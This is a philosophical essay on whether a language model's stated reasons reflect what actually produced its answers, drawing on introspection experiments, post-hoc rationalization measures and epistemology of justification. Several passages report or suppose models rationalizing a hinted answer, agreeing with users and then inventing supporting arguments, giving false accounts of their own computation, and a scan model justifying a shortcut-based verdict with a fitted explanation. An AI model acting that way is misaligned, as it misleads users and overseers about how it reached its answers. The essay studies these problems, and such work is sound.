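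They also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the request, the model mentioned lightning only when it named the thought. The report therefore depended on the model's internal state. But the model was naming something present in its activations, which is easier than identifying what led to an earlier answer.

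An explanation given after an answer also has to pass a test that *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls internality. A model fails this test if it infers that its internal state was unusual from something odd in its own earlier text. Suppose we replace a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and it answers "Sacramento" and then explains that it was thinking of California. It could have inferred this from the word "Sacramento".

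*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly requires a report to depend on internal states and not just on the input. The evidence that models have access to their internal states is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, models' judgments about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

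A number with more than one factorization, such as 1001 (7 × 143 or 11 × 91), would make a better test. Suppose researchers found that an internal state representing 7 × 143 had led a model to answer that 1001 is not prime. They could replace that state with one representing 11 × 91 while the model was answering, and then ask for the reason. The question and answer would be identical, so the text would contain no sign of the change. If the model's explanation now cited 11 × 91, it would depend on the state that produced the answer, as case D requires.

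### How the question can change the state

Asking for a reason may create the state that the explanation then reports. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked what came next, the model supplied an adjective, but the directions for "adjective" weren't active. When asked which part of speech came next, the model activated those directions while it read the same passage. It used the grammatical information both times, but apparently put it into a reportable form only when the question required it.

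*Don't Ask* (2026) found a related problem with asking a model to rate its own state on a numerical scale. Altering the state changed the rating as expected, so the rating depended on the state. But asking the question disturbed the state, which makes the rating a poor guide to what the state was before.

Likewise, in case B, asking why 91 is not prime may lead the model to work out 7 × 13 for the first time. A probe applied after this follow-up question would find the factorization, as it would in case D, so researchers have to look for it in the activations from before the model answered.

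### Reasoning written for a supplied answer

If a model is given an answer and then writes reasoning that leads to it, the reasoning can't be a record of how the model reached the answer. Developers use this method to make training data when they have good answers without reasoning. A user can also supply the answer. Anthropic found that Claude, given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the suggested answer.

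Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a supplied answer influences such reasoning. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the supplied answer and *R* the reasoning. They used three measures:

- **Shared words:** how much of the answer's distinctive wording reappears in *R*, leaving out words already in *Q*.
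- **Influence during writing:** the average over *R* of H(next token | *Q*, *R* so far) − H(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far), where H is the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is high if seeing the answer makes the reasoning much easier to predict.
- **Recoverability:** 1 − ℓ(*A* | *Q*, *R*) / ℓ(*A* | *Q*), where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It is high if the reasoning makes the answer much easier to predict. Negative values count as zero.

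The table gives average scores for a model with 4 billion parameters under three kinds of instruction. Peng and colleagues scaled the scores using reference texts, including reasoning written without the answer and copies of the answer.

| Instruction | Shared words | Influence during writing | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do so without revealing the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
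| Plan the steps in abstract terms first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer, it used slightly fewer of the answer's words, but the answer influenced its writing more. They compare this to people who think of a white bear because they were told not to. Planning the steps first reduced all three scores.

However, the model could see the answer under all three instructions, so planning made the reasoning look more like a record of how the answer was found without making it one. Claude Opus 4.6's average rating of how answer-driven the text appeared fell from 3.56 to 2.70 when a model with extra training in planning wrote the reasoning. All these texts were written after the answer was known, so a reader's impression of an explanation is a poor way to tell case B from case D.

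The measure of influence during writing can't separate the two cases either. In case D the answer is also in the conversation, and it may make the explanation easier to predict even if the explanation also draws on the state that produced the answer. A more informative test would be to change the model's answer from "not prime" to "prime" and ask for its reasons. If it claimed that 91 has no factors, it would be writing to fit the text. If it objected and cited 7 × 13, it would be drawing on something else, though it might have worked out the factorization only then.

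### Whether the explanation comes to sustain the answer

A newly constructed explanation may still support the answer from then on, as the trial evidence supported Miss Not's belief after she reviewed her notes. None of these experiments tests this, but Peng and colleagues' recoverability measure comes close. In the invented table for 91, adding the factorization without a remark from the user raised the probability of "not prime" from 0.40 to 0.93. If we treat the answer as a single token, its unscaled recoverability is 1 − log 0.93 / log 0.40, or about 0.92.

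This shows that the factorization could produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the factorization sustains an answer the model has already given. The measure can also exaggerate small effects. With the remark present, the factorization raised the probability only from 0.95 to 0.97, but the same formula gives a score of 0.41.

A direct test would compare conversations that differ only in what follows the first answer. The false factorization of 9677 suits this test because a user can refute it honestly. Suppose a model answers that 9677 is not prime and gives 13 × 745 as its reason. The user then asks, "Are you sure?" The table shows invented probabilities that the model stands by its answer, depending on what sustains the answer.

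| Text between the first answer and the question | The factorization helps | Only the first answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant calculation | 60% | 60% |
| The factorization | 90% | 60% |
| The factorization, then "13 × 745 is 9685" | 60% | 60% |
| The factorization, then a correction of an irrelevant calculation | 90% | 60% |

The first two rows show whether the explanation makes the model less likely to abandon its answer when challenged. The irrelevant calculation should be about as long as the factorization, in case extra text alone has this effect. The last two rows show whether the model abandons its answer because its reason has failed or because a user has corrected it. If it does so equally often after both corrections, it is probably just deferring to the user. The model might also become less confident than it would have been without any explanation, since a refuted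 argument can make the answer look careless.

Deleting the factorization from the conversation and running the model again would be the same as running it on a conversation in which it never gave that explanation, so this wouldn't be a separate test. The deleted explanation leaves no trace, whereas a person who forgets a reason may still be more confident because she once had it.

The comparison has to allow for a model's tendency to continue what it has started. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude began to answer a dangerous request and stopped only after finishing the sentence, because features that promote grammar and consistency kept it going. A model might stick to 13 × 745 in the same way, without treating it as a reason. In that case, a refutation should make little difference.

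Explanations may also affect later answers through training. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had implanted. So a model's readiness to give certain reasons can influence what it does before anyone asks for them. But this effect came from changes to the weights, not from an explanation in a single conversation.

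## Can having a reason be defined by the ability to believe well?

In case B, the model had not worked out the factorization 7 × 13 when it answered "not prime", but it could have. That ability doesn't make the factorization the basis of the answer, but the model might still have had a good reason and failed to use it, as Miss Not did. Whether it had one depends on what it takes to have a reason.

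On the usual view, we first explain what reasons a person has, and then define a doxastically justified belief as one that she properly bases on good enough reasons. Alvin Goldman and Turri reverse the order. Roughly, they think a person has propositional justification for something when she can come to believe it in a justified way.

### Good premises and a bad rule

Turri objects to the usual view with the example of Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy. Both know that the Spurs, a basketball team, will play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will win if they do. Both conclude from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, but Lacy uses what Turri calls modus profusus: from p and q, infer any r.

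Lacy's rule would also have let him conclude that the Spurs will lose, so his belief isn't justified, even though he has the same excellent reasons as Ponens and bases his belief on them. Turri compares him to a carpenter who builds a bad deck from the finest lumber.

The example doesn't depend on a particular theory of basing. Even if the premises cause both beliefs in the normal way, and each man thinks his premises are an impeccable reason for his conclusion, Lacy's belief still isn't justified.

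A language model could be in Lacy's position. Suppose it follows the rule that a number is not prime if it is the product of two whole numbers, which is a bad rule because one of the factors may be 1. The model writes 91 = 7 × 13 and correctly concludes that 91 is not prime. Replacing the factorization with an irrelevant line would change the model's answer, so on the causal view the answer is based on the factorization. But the model would also conclude from 97 = 1 × 97 that 97 is not prime. Such an experiment can therefore show that an answer is based on a good reason without showing that it is doxastically justified. To show that it is justified, we also have to test the model's rule on other numbers.

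The usual reply to Turri is that Lacy hasn't based his belief *properly* on his reasons. Demircioglu (2019), in *The priority of propositional justification*, distinguishes psychological basing from epistemic basing. Psychological basing requires only believing something for a reason, while epistemic basing also requires using that reason in an epistemically adequate way. He argues that the usual view was always about epistemic basing. When Firth first distinguished the two kinds of justification, he already required people to arrive at a belief in a way that corresponds appropriately to the evidence for it.

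Volpe (2017), in *Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, gives a similar reply and suggests two ways to explain proper basing. The belief might have to come from a genuine competence in logic or probability, or from reasoning that someone could justifiably believe carries justification from the premises to the conclusion.

This reply preserves the usual formula but makes it less clear that propositional justification comes first. The first suggestion explains justified belief partly by an ability, and Goldman and Turri also start from abilities. The second uses the notion of a justified belief, which the formula was supposed to explain.

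### Starting from the justified belief

Silva and Oliveira quote Goldman's definition from 1979. On this definition, a person has propositional justification for p at time t if and only if

1. a reliable way of forming beliefs is available to her, and
2. if she applied it to her total cognitive state at t, she would very soon believe p, and this belief would be doxastically justified.

Goldman can define doxastic justification without mentioning reasons. For him, a belief is doxastically justified if it results from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs in the relevant circumstances.

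Turri's proposal is weaker. He holds that if p is propositionally justified for someone, this is because she currently has at least one means of coming to believe p that would make her belief doxastically justified. He doesn't claim that having such a means is always enough for propositional justification. Suppose a logic student knows all the rules he needs to prove one of De Morgan's laws, that "not both p and q" is equivalent to "not p or not q". He could do the proof, notice that he had done it, and justifiably believe that he had proved the law. But he has no justification for believing this now, because he hasn't yet done the proof that would give him the evidence. Goldman's requirement that the belief follow very soon may exclude this student, but it wouldn't exclude one who could do the proof much faster.

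Silva and Oliveira summarize a different argument, from Hilary Kornblith, for starting from doxastic justification. Psychologists have found that people's inductive reasoning doesn't follow the probability calculus, or any other standard that philosophers would think of in advance. If such standards determine what we have justification to believe, and a justified belief must be based on reasons that meet them, then hardly any of our inductive beliefs are justified. Kornblith avoids this conclusion by asking which of our ways of reasoning are in fact reliable.

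On this approach, to find out what someone has justification to believe, we have to study how she forms beliefs as well as examine her evidence. Critics see this as a drawback, but it is hard to avoid with language models, since nobody can tell from a prompt alone what a given model can derive from it.

### Conclusions that are out of reach

Turri discusses the example of Ron, who knows that invading Iran would be catastrophically stupid, and that if it would be, the United States ought not to do it. But after years of Fox News and right-wing talk radio, Ron is psychologically incapable of believing, of any country, that the United States ought not to invade it. So he seems to have justification for a conclusion he has no means of believing. Turri answers that we idealize a little when we judge such cases, and consider what a normal adult would conclude from what Ron knows.

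The standard of a normal adult doesn't suit everyone. Suppose Cedric, the best logician in the world, has devised an algorithm that would quickly show him that a statement T follows from some axioms. He seems to have justification for believing this, though a normal adult could never work it out. Turri therefore uses the normal standard for people who fall below it, and a person's own typical performance for people who exceed it. This fits both cases, but the only obvious reason for using two standards is that no single standard fits both.

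In *A dispositional analysis of propositional and doxastic justification*, Vahid (2016) discusses another problem, which Paul Silva raised. In Silva's example, some creatures are almost exactly like us, but their nature prevents them from forming certain beliefs. One of them and a drugged human have the same evidence for p and appreciate it equally well, but neither can believe p. By Turri's standard, the human may have justification for p, because a normal human could believe it, but the creature can't, because being unable to believe p is normal for its kind. This difference hardly seems to affect what their evidence supports.

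Suppose an ordinary adult understands the axioms in Cedric's problem but couldn't find a proof of T in a lifetime. Some philosophers measure her justification by what an ideally rational thinker would believe. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* describes such thinkers as perfectly rational and computationally unlimited. Smithies (2015) argues in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* that rationality requires logical omniscience. On such a view, she has justification for believing that T follows, and for believing every other logical truth.

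It is sensible for her to suspend judgement about T. But an ideal thinker wouldn't suspend judgement, so by the ideal standard she has no propositional justification for doing so. If a doxastically justified attitude must also be propositionally justified, as most philosophers think, then her caution is unjustified. Kim (2023), in *Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification*, argues that we must reject the ideal standard because it separates justification from responsible and competent thinking. In Kim's view, what we have justification to believe depends on our cognitive capacities, so we must explain propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification.

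Choosing a more realistic standard is not easy either. Sven Rosenkranz holds that we have justification to believe p if and only if we are in no position to know that we are in no position to know p. He also wants to avoid logical omniscience by idealizing thinkers only in realistic ways. Waxman (2022) argues in *Justification as ignorance and logical omniscience* that this account of justification conflicts with that aim.

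Volpe thinks that people who disagree about such cases may be using different degrees of idealization, and he distinguishes five. His example is Peppe, an Italian activist who knows that leaving the euro would be a disaster for Italy and that, if so, Italy should not leave. A drug has temporarily impaired his ability to reason logically, so he relies on an online poll instead of drawing the conclusion. The table applies the five degrees to Peppe and to the adult who can't prove T.

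| p is justified for a person when | Peppe | The adult and T |
|---|---|---|
| she is justified to believe p, just as she is | No | No |
| any normal reasoner with similar evidence, beliefs and doubts is justified to believe p | Yes | No |
| any unimpeded reasoner with similar evidence is justified to believe p | Yes | No |
| some actual reasoner with similar evidence is justified to believe p | Yes | Yes, because of Cedric |
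| a possible reasoner with similar evidence might be justified to believe p | Yes | Yes |

An unimpeded reasoner has at least normal abilities, believes nothing unjustified and disbelieves nothing that is adequately justified, but need not be logically omniscient.

Volpe thinks all five are legitimate, as long as we say which one we mean. But he gives a special place to the first, on which a person has justification only if it is reasonably easy for her to form a justified belief. This is the sense that matters when we ask what it would be responsible for her to believe, because we can't blame her for ignoring reasons she has no access to. So Volpe accepts a link between justification and ability without accepting that doxastic justification comes first. He thinks the link comes from the connection between justification and responsibility.

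This seems the best way to treat the case of the adult who can't prove T. The axioms support T whether or not she can see that they do, and she would be wrong to believe T on a hunch. Both sides can accept both claims.

### When forming the belief destroys the justification

Vahid proposes that propositional justification is a disposition. Suppose two people in a city see smoke and fire engines but fail to infer that there is a fire. They are still better placed to believe it than someone at home who has seen nothing. Vahid compares this to the difference between a glass and a piece of metal before anyone strikes them. Propositional justification is like the glass's fragility, forming the belief is like striking the glass, and doxastic justification is like the glass breaking. Someone can therefore have justification for a belief she never forms, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody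 ever strikes it.

The comparison raises the problem of finkish dispositions, because forming a belief may remove the justification for it. In an example Turri adapts from Jonathan Kvanvig, Sanders is learning physics and has only ever thought about force as mass times acceleration. He has excellent reason to believe that he has never considered whether force equals mass *divided* by acceleration. But as soon as he forms this belief, he has considered it. Turri replies that Sanders really has justification for believing that he has never considered it *before*, which he can believe without difficulty.

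A small change to the example avoids this reply. Suppose a man's diaries show that he almost never thinks about elephants. He has good evidence that he won't think about them today, but he can't form this belief without thinking about them. Adding "before" doesn't help, because the claim covers the whole day.

Vahid answers such examples by pointing out that a belief is justified or unjustified as soon as someone forms it. The man would lose his justification at that moment, so he would never have both the justification and an unjustified belief. But this doesn't save the claim that he has justification only if the belief would be justified if he formed it. He has justification while he is thinking about something else, but if he formed the belief then, it would be unjustified.

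Vahid has another objection to the simple conditional, which he develops from work by Jim Pryor. Suppose a woman doubts her colour vision for no good reason and then looks at a red table. Her experience still gives her justification to believe that the table is red, but the belief would be irrational if she formed it despite her doubt. We could add the condition that the person has no such doubt, but we can identify the relevant doubts only by their effect on justification, so the definition would be circular. Vahid concludes that no conditional defines propositional justification, and that it is simply a disposition to believe something with doxastic justification. This protects the account from counterexamples but makes it less informative, because we need some conditional to test whether anyone has the disposition.

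A model can also destroy its justification by stating a conclusion. If the word "elephant" hasn't appeared in a conversation, the text gives the model excellent evidence that it doesn't appear there, but writing that claim makes it false. Turri's reply works here, since the model can write that the word had not appeared before.

Part of the dispute may be about what it means for one kind of justification to be prior to the other. Melis (2018), in *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, distinguishes conceptual from theoretical priority. Doxastic justification is conceptually prior if we need the idea of a justified belief to understand what it is to have justification for a belief one doesn't hold. Propositional justification can still be theoretically prior, because a theory may use it to explain why some beliefs are justified and others aren't. Similarly, we can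 understand what turning is without knowing about steering wheels, even though a theory of driving uses them to explain how a car turns. Melis concludes that the two kinds of justification are intertwined. If so, Goldman and Turri may be right about the concepts, while the usual view better explains why Lacy's belief is unjustified.

### A derivation found in 2% of runs

Suppose we give a model the axioms in Cedric's problem and ask whether T follows from them. In 2% of runs it writes a sound derivation and concludes that T follows. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one sound derivation in 100 runs is

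1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

With 10 runs the probability is about 18%, and with 35 it is just over half.

The model may lack justification for T even if it would probably find a derivation in 100 attempts. Normal sampling gives almost any text at least a tiny chance of appearing. A derivation with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion runs. If success within some number of attempts were always enough for justification, a model would have justification for every conclusion with a derivation short enough to write. A standard meant to reflect the model's abilities would then be close to the standard for an ideal thinker.

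We can apply Volpe's distinctions by treating each run as a separate reasoner with the same evidence. In his first sense, T is not justified for the model in a single run, because a 2% chance of success doesn't make it reasonably easy to form a justified belief. In his fourth sense, T is justified as soon as one run succeeds, so the probability that T becomes justified within 100 runs is 87%. In his fifth sense, T is justified before we run the model, and would be even if this model had no chance of finding a derivation.

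On Goldman's definition, the model doesn't have justification for T if the available process is a single run, because that run probably wouldn't end in a belief that T follows. We could instead run the model 100 times and have a program check every derivation. This process is reliable and would probably produce the conclusion, but it is available to the people who operate the system, not to the model in one conversation.

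Turri's condition is easier to meet, because it requires only that the model have some means that would produce a justified belief if it worked. The derivation may be such a means, even if the model rarely finds it. But Turri doesn't treat having such a means as sufficient. His standard is a typical performance by a competent member of the same kind, so to apply it we have to decide what kind a model belongs to. A larger model might prove T nearly every time and a smaller one never, and models have no obvious counterpart to a normal adult.

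If justification is a disposition, as Vahid thinks, we have to decide how often a disposition must show itself. We wouldn't call a tumbler fragile if it broke in 2% of falls, even though it would probably break at least once in 100 falls. But we would call a climbing rope dangerously weak if it snapped on 2% of climbs. The threshold depends on our purposes. A mathematician with a proof checker might reasonably say that the model can prove T, while a user who will see only one reply should not.

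### What the runs have in common

The 87% figure also assumes that the runs are independent, each with a 2% chance of success. Suppose the model always finds the derivation with 2% of the wordings of the question and never finds it with the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but if we choose one wording at random and run it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is only 2%. This model has a perfectly reliable ability to find the derivation when the wording is suitable, whereas the first model has only a 2% chance on each run with any wording.

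However, a prompt doesn't count as the right wording if it helps only because it contains the crucial step of the proof. Such a prompt gives the model new evidence, so success doesn't show what the model could have concluded without that evidence.

The success rate also depends on the sampling settings. If the system always picks the most likely next token, every run on the same prompt should be the same, so 100 runs are no more likely to produce a success than one. The same weights, prompt and axioms can therefore give a success rate of 2% with one setting and zero with another.

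Someone also has to pick out the sound derivation. If 90 of the 100 runs conclude that T doesn't follow, the most common answer will be wrong. Showing the model all its attempts may not help either. In an example from Silva and Oliveira, Miss Stubborn correctly infers Mansour's guilt after Sherlock Holmes, who is usually right, has mistakenly told her that the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Her belief seems unjustified, as So-Hyun's did after the statistician's assurance. A model that keeps to its one sound derivation and ignores 90 attempts that contradict it is in a similar position, unless it can check the derivation and find the mistakes in the others.

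The permitted length of reasoning often matters most. Gemma 2 9B did much better on Cox and colleagues' logic questions with written reasoning than without it. Suppose the model in case B would find 7 × 13 in nearly every run if it could write out its steps first. Then, in Volpe's first sense, it had justification for "not prime" apart from the user's remark and failed to use it. If the user had asked for a one-word answer with no reasoning beforehand, the model had this justification only if it could factorize 91 internally. So anyone who claims that a model already had a good reason should state the prompt, sampling settings, length of reasoning and number of attempts they are assuming.

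## What a good explanation is worth when it was not the basis

In case B, the user says that 91 is not prime, and the model gives that answer for that reason alone, then proves it with 7 × 13. The proof may not justify the model's own answer, but it may still be enough to give a reader a justified belief that 91 is not prime.

### Reliable answers with idle reasons

On Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so a model's answer could be justified even though its stated reason played no part in producing it. In case C, the answer comes from a stored association between 91 and "not prime". If the model's other such associations are mostly right, a reliabilist can count the answer as justified, much as we would for a person who remembers that 91 isn't prime.

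In case B, the answer is only as reliable as the user. Suppose a model always agrees with users about primes, and users are right 98% of the time about two-digit numbers and 60% of the time about larger ones. Agreeing with users about two-digit numbers is a reliable process, but agreeing with users about numbers in general may not be. Both descriptions fit how the model answered about 91, so reliabilists have to say which one to use in judging whether the process was reliable.

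Reliabilism fits easily with the causal view of basing, since both are about what produced or sustains a belief. It fits badly with doxastic theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, on such a theory a belief can be based on a good reason, and so presumably be justified, even if nothing caused it in an appropriate way. Suppose users are wrong about primes as often as they are right. A model agrees with a user's true remark that 91 is not prime, then writes 7 × 13 and judges this to be a good reason for the belief. On Tolliver's theory, the model's continuing belief is now based on the factorization. A reliabilist will still call the belief unjustified if only the user's remark sustains it. To accept both views, we would have to add that basing a belief on a good reason justifies it only if the process behind the belief is reliable.

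Reliabilism has its own difficulty with people who reason well in bad circumstances. If a demon feeds someone false experiences, most of her beliefs are false, but she seems justified in holding them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* quotes a critic who argues that if a person's belief fits her evidence, we can't hold her responsible for circumstances she can't know about. This objection may be weaker for language models, because it is unclear whether a model is responsible for anything.

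### The debasing demon

Schaffer's debasing demon turns the difference between having a good reason and believing for that reason into an argument for scepticism. Descartes's demon makes our beliefs false. Schaffer's can leave our beliefs true and our reasons good, but it makes us believe by guessing while it seems to us that we followed the evidence. Bondy and Carter set out his three premises, which are roughly these:

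1. A person knows something only if she formed her belief by basing it properly on the evidence.
2. She could form any belief on an improper basis.
3. Whenever she does, it could later seem to her that the basis was proper.

Descartes's demon could not deceive him about his own existence, because he had to exist to be deceived. But even a person's belief in her own existence could be based on a guess, so Schaffer's demon threatens every belief.

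The premises show at most that any belief might be debased, so a sceptic needs a further step to conclude that we know nothing. According to Cunningham's *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism*, Anthony Brueckner thinks this step relies on the principle that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. On that principle, a knower must also be in a position to know that her belief is properly based, which she can't be if she can't rule out the demon. Brueckner rejects the principle. If he is right, Miss Knowit can know that Mansour is guilty without being able to show that no demon has interfered with her.

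Ballantyne and Evans (2013), in *Schaffer's Demon*, argue that the sceptic has to attack justification, and can do so only by denying a plausible thesis about it. According to *Open Problems*, a survey of the debate, the thesis is that a person's answer to whether p also determines her answer to whether she is justified in believing p. We learn nothing about whether 91 is prime by thinking about the demon, so doing so shouldn't change our answer to either question. *Open Problems* objects that this assumes the person has already found out whether p, which is what the sceptic doubts.

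Bondy and Carter argue that the demon is impossible. Suppose it makes someone believe something for a bad reason and later makes her think she believed it for a good one, though she still believes it only for the bad reason. If thinking a reason good is enough for basing, her belief is based on the good reason. If thinking a reason good is necessary for basing, her belief is no longer based on the bad reason, because she doesn't think that reason is good. And if a basis must cause the belief through the person's own cognitive traits, as Turri holds, the bad reason was never a basis, because it caused the belief through the demon's interference.

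Cunningham replies that a debased belief need not be based on any reason at all, since the demon might make wishful thinking sustain it. This seems right, because showing that the bad reason is not a basis doesn't show that the good one is. Only the first of Bondy and Carter's arguments supports the claim that the belief has a good basis, and it relies on the theory challenged by Ezekiel's case.

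### Which replies carry over to a model

Debasing may be fairly common even among people. *The Debasing Demon Resurrected* (2024) compares the demon's work to implicit bias. In a similar example from Christopher Peacocke, which Cunningham discusses, a woman judges for good reasons that foreign degrees are of the same standard as her own country's, but her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it.

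Training can have the same effect on a language model as the demon has on the person, by leaving the model with a habit of agreeing with users and then producing good arguments for what they said. Bondy and Carter argue that the bad reason is not a basis for the person's belief, because the demon interferes with the person's own way of forming beliefs. This causal argument doesn't carry over to the model, because a tendency to agree with users is one of the model's own dispositions. The user's remark can therefore be a basis of the answer, even on Turri's account.

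Brueckner's reply applies better to language models. A model doesn't need to know how it reached an answer for the answer to be well based, so Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't show that its answer was unjustified. However, the reply works only for answers that are well based, so it doesn't help in case B.

Ballantyne and Evans's reply concerns what the model should say next. If we tell the model that it called 91 "not prime" only because of the user's remark, it doesn't have to withdraw the claim, since it can check that 7 × 13 = 91. The check gives the model a good reason to repeat its answer, but it doesn't change what the first answer was based on.

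Earl Conee, in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted*, accepts that a demon could debase our beliefs but thinks we can still know that it hasn't. As Cunningham explains, part of Conee's evidence is our strong impression of relying on our reasons when we draw a conclusion. Cunningham's sceptic answers that the demon's victims would have the same impression. A language model user who has only the transcript is in a similar position, because the transcript can be the same in cases A and C. Researchers can do better because they can change the factorization and see whether the answer changes.

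### Proofs that a reader can check

A reader who multiplies 7 by 13, gets 91, and concludes that 91 is not prime has a justified belief based on the factorization, whichever of the four cases the model was in. Her belief would be just as justified if she had found the factorization on a scrap of paper.

She does have to check the factorization, though. If she only glances at it and believes the model as soon as it answers, her belief is based on the model's word, and the model's reliability matters after all. Suppose she had asked GPT-4 about 9677 and it had offered the factorization 13 × 745. If she checked the multiplication, she would get 9685 and reject the argument, but if she only glanced at it, she would believe something false.

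Computers can now do some of this checking for much harder proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra, which it had not yet released, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript along with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs contain no uses of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

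According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the mathematical arguments came from the model, while people at the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. The blogger thezvi, quoting the announcement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, adds that the model wrote the Lean proofs after the manuscripts and that OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution. A Lean proof is therefore a kind of explanation written after the answer, and it may differ from how the model found the result. Even if the narration were entirely made up, the proof would be just as good. The narration matters to a mathematician who wants to learn how to find such proofs.

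Most people who accept a result because Lean has checked it can't follow the proof. Their belief is based on the checker's reliability, not on the mathematical argument. They also have to trust that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass the check. Neither the checker's reliability nor the match between the two statements depends on what led the model to the result.

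Without a formal proof, whether an explanation can be checked depends on who is reading it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research problems in specialized fields, where proofs are hard to verify without expert review. An expert may be able to check such a proof as the first reader checked 7 × 13, but other readers have to rely on the expert.

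### Reasons that a reader cannot check

A valid proof remains valid whatever it leaves out, but a medical or legal argument can mislead because of what it omits. Suppose a model tells a woman that she will probably win a lawsuit and cites two cases. She can look them up and find that both are real and favour her, but unless she knows the law, she can't tell whether the model ignored ten cases that went the other way.

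Sometimes the reader can't check even the stated reasons. Suppose a model examines a scan of a lump and reports that it is benign because its edges are smooth. The patient can't read scans. She may know that 80% of such lumps are benign, and that the model calls 90% of benign lumps benign but also 20% of malignant ones. On these invented figures, the verdict alone should make her about 95% confident that the lump is benign:

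(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

How much the explanation adds depends on why the model mentions smooth edges. The table gives invented figures for how often the model mentions them after calling a lump benign.

| What leads the model to mention smooth edges | When the lump is benign | When it is malignant | Patient's confidence that it is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edges in the scan | 80% | 30% | 98% |
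| The verdict it has just given | 80% | 80% | 95% |

In the second row, the model is equally likely to mention smooth edges whether or not its verdict is right, so the explanation adds no evidence that the verdict is right. It may still reassure the patient, who can't tell which row describes the model.

An explanation could also be useful without giving the basis of the verdict. Something other than the edges might have led the model to call the lump benign, and the model might have assessed the edges only when it wrote the explanation. The remark about the edges would then be further evidence about the lump, but a false account of how the model reached its verdict. A doctor who can examine the edges herself doesn't need to know whether they led to the verdict in order to check the stated reason.

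### When the circumstances change

Suppose the model's verdict actually depends on the type of scan. Doctors order a detailed scan when a lump worries them, which happens with 10% of benign lumps and 80% of malignant ones. The model calls a lump benign whenever the scan is the ordinary type, then mentions smooth edges to fit the verdict. This produces the rates the patient was given, and the model classifies 88% of lumps correctly.

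Then the hospital buys a new machine and gives everyone the detailed scan. The benign lumps have edges as smooth as before, and smooth edges are still a good sign that a lump is benign. But the model now calls every lump malignant, so it is right about only 20% of them. If the hospital had given everyone the ordinary scan, the model would have called every lump benign and missed every cancer.

Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that the new machine would make no difference. A reliabilist can say, perhaps correctly, that the model's verdicts were justified before the change and unjustified afterwards. But the hospital needed to know in advance that the model's reliability depended on the type of scan, and the model's past accuracy couldn't show this.

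Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model is right for the right reasons. Quanta Magazine describes work by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute which found that reasoning models can solve carefully designed visual puzzles with superficial shortcuts. Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them, but she accepts that a system such as AlphaFold can be useful even when nobody knows how it predicts protein structures. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do.

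Bubeck's attitude is reasonable for mathematics with a proof checker. If the model's methods stop working on a new kind of problem, the checker will reject its proofs, and nobody has to believe a false theorem. The hospital has no such check on each verdict and may learn of the mistakes only from later biopsies. It could have found the problem beforehand by testing the model on both an ordinary and a detailed scan of the same lumps.
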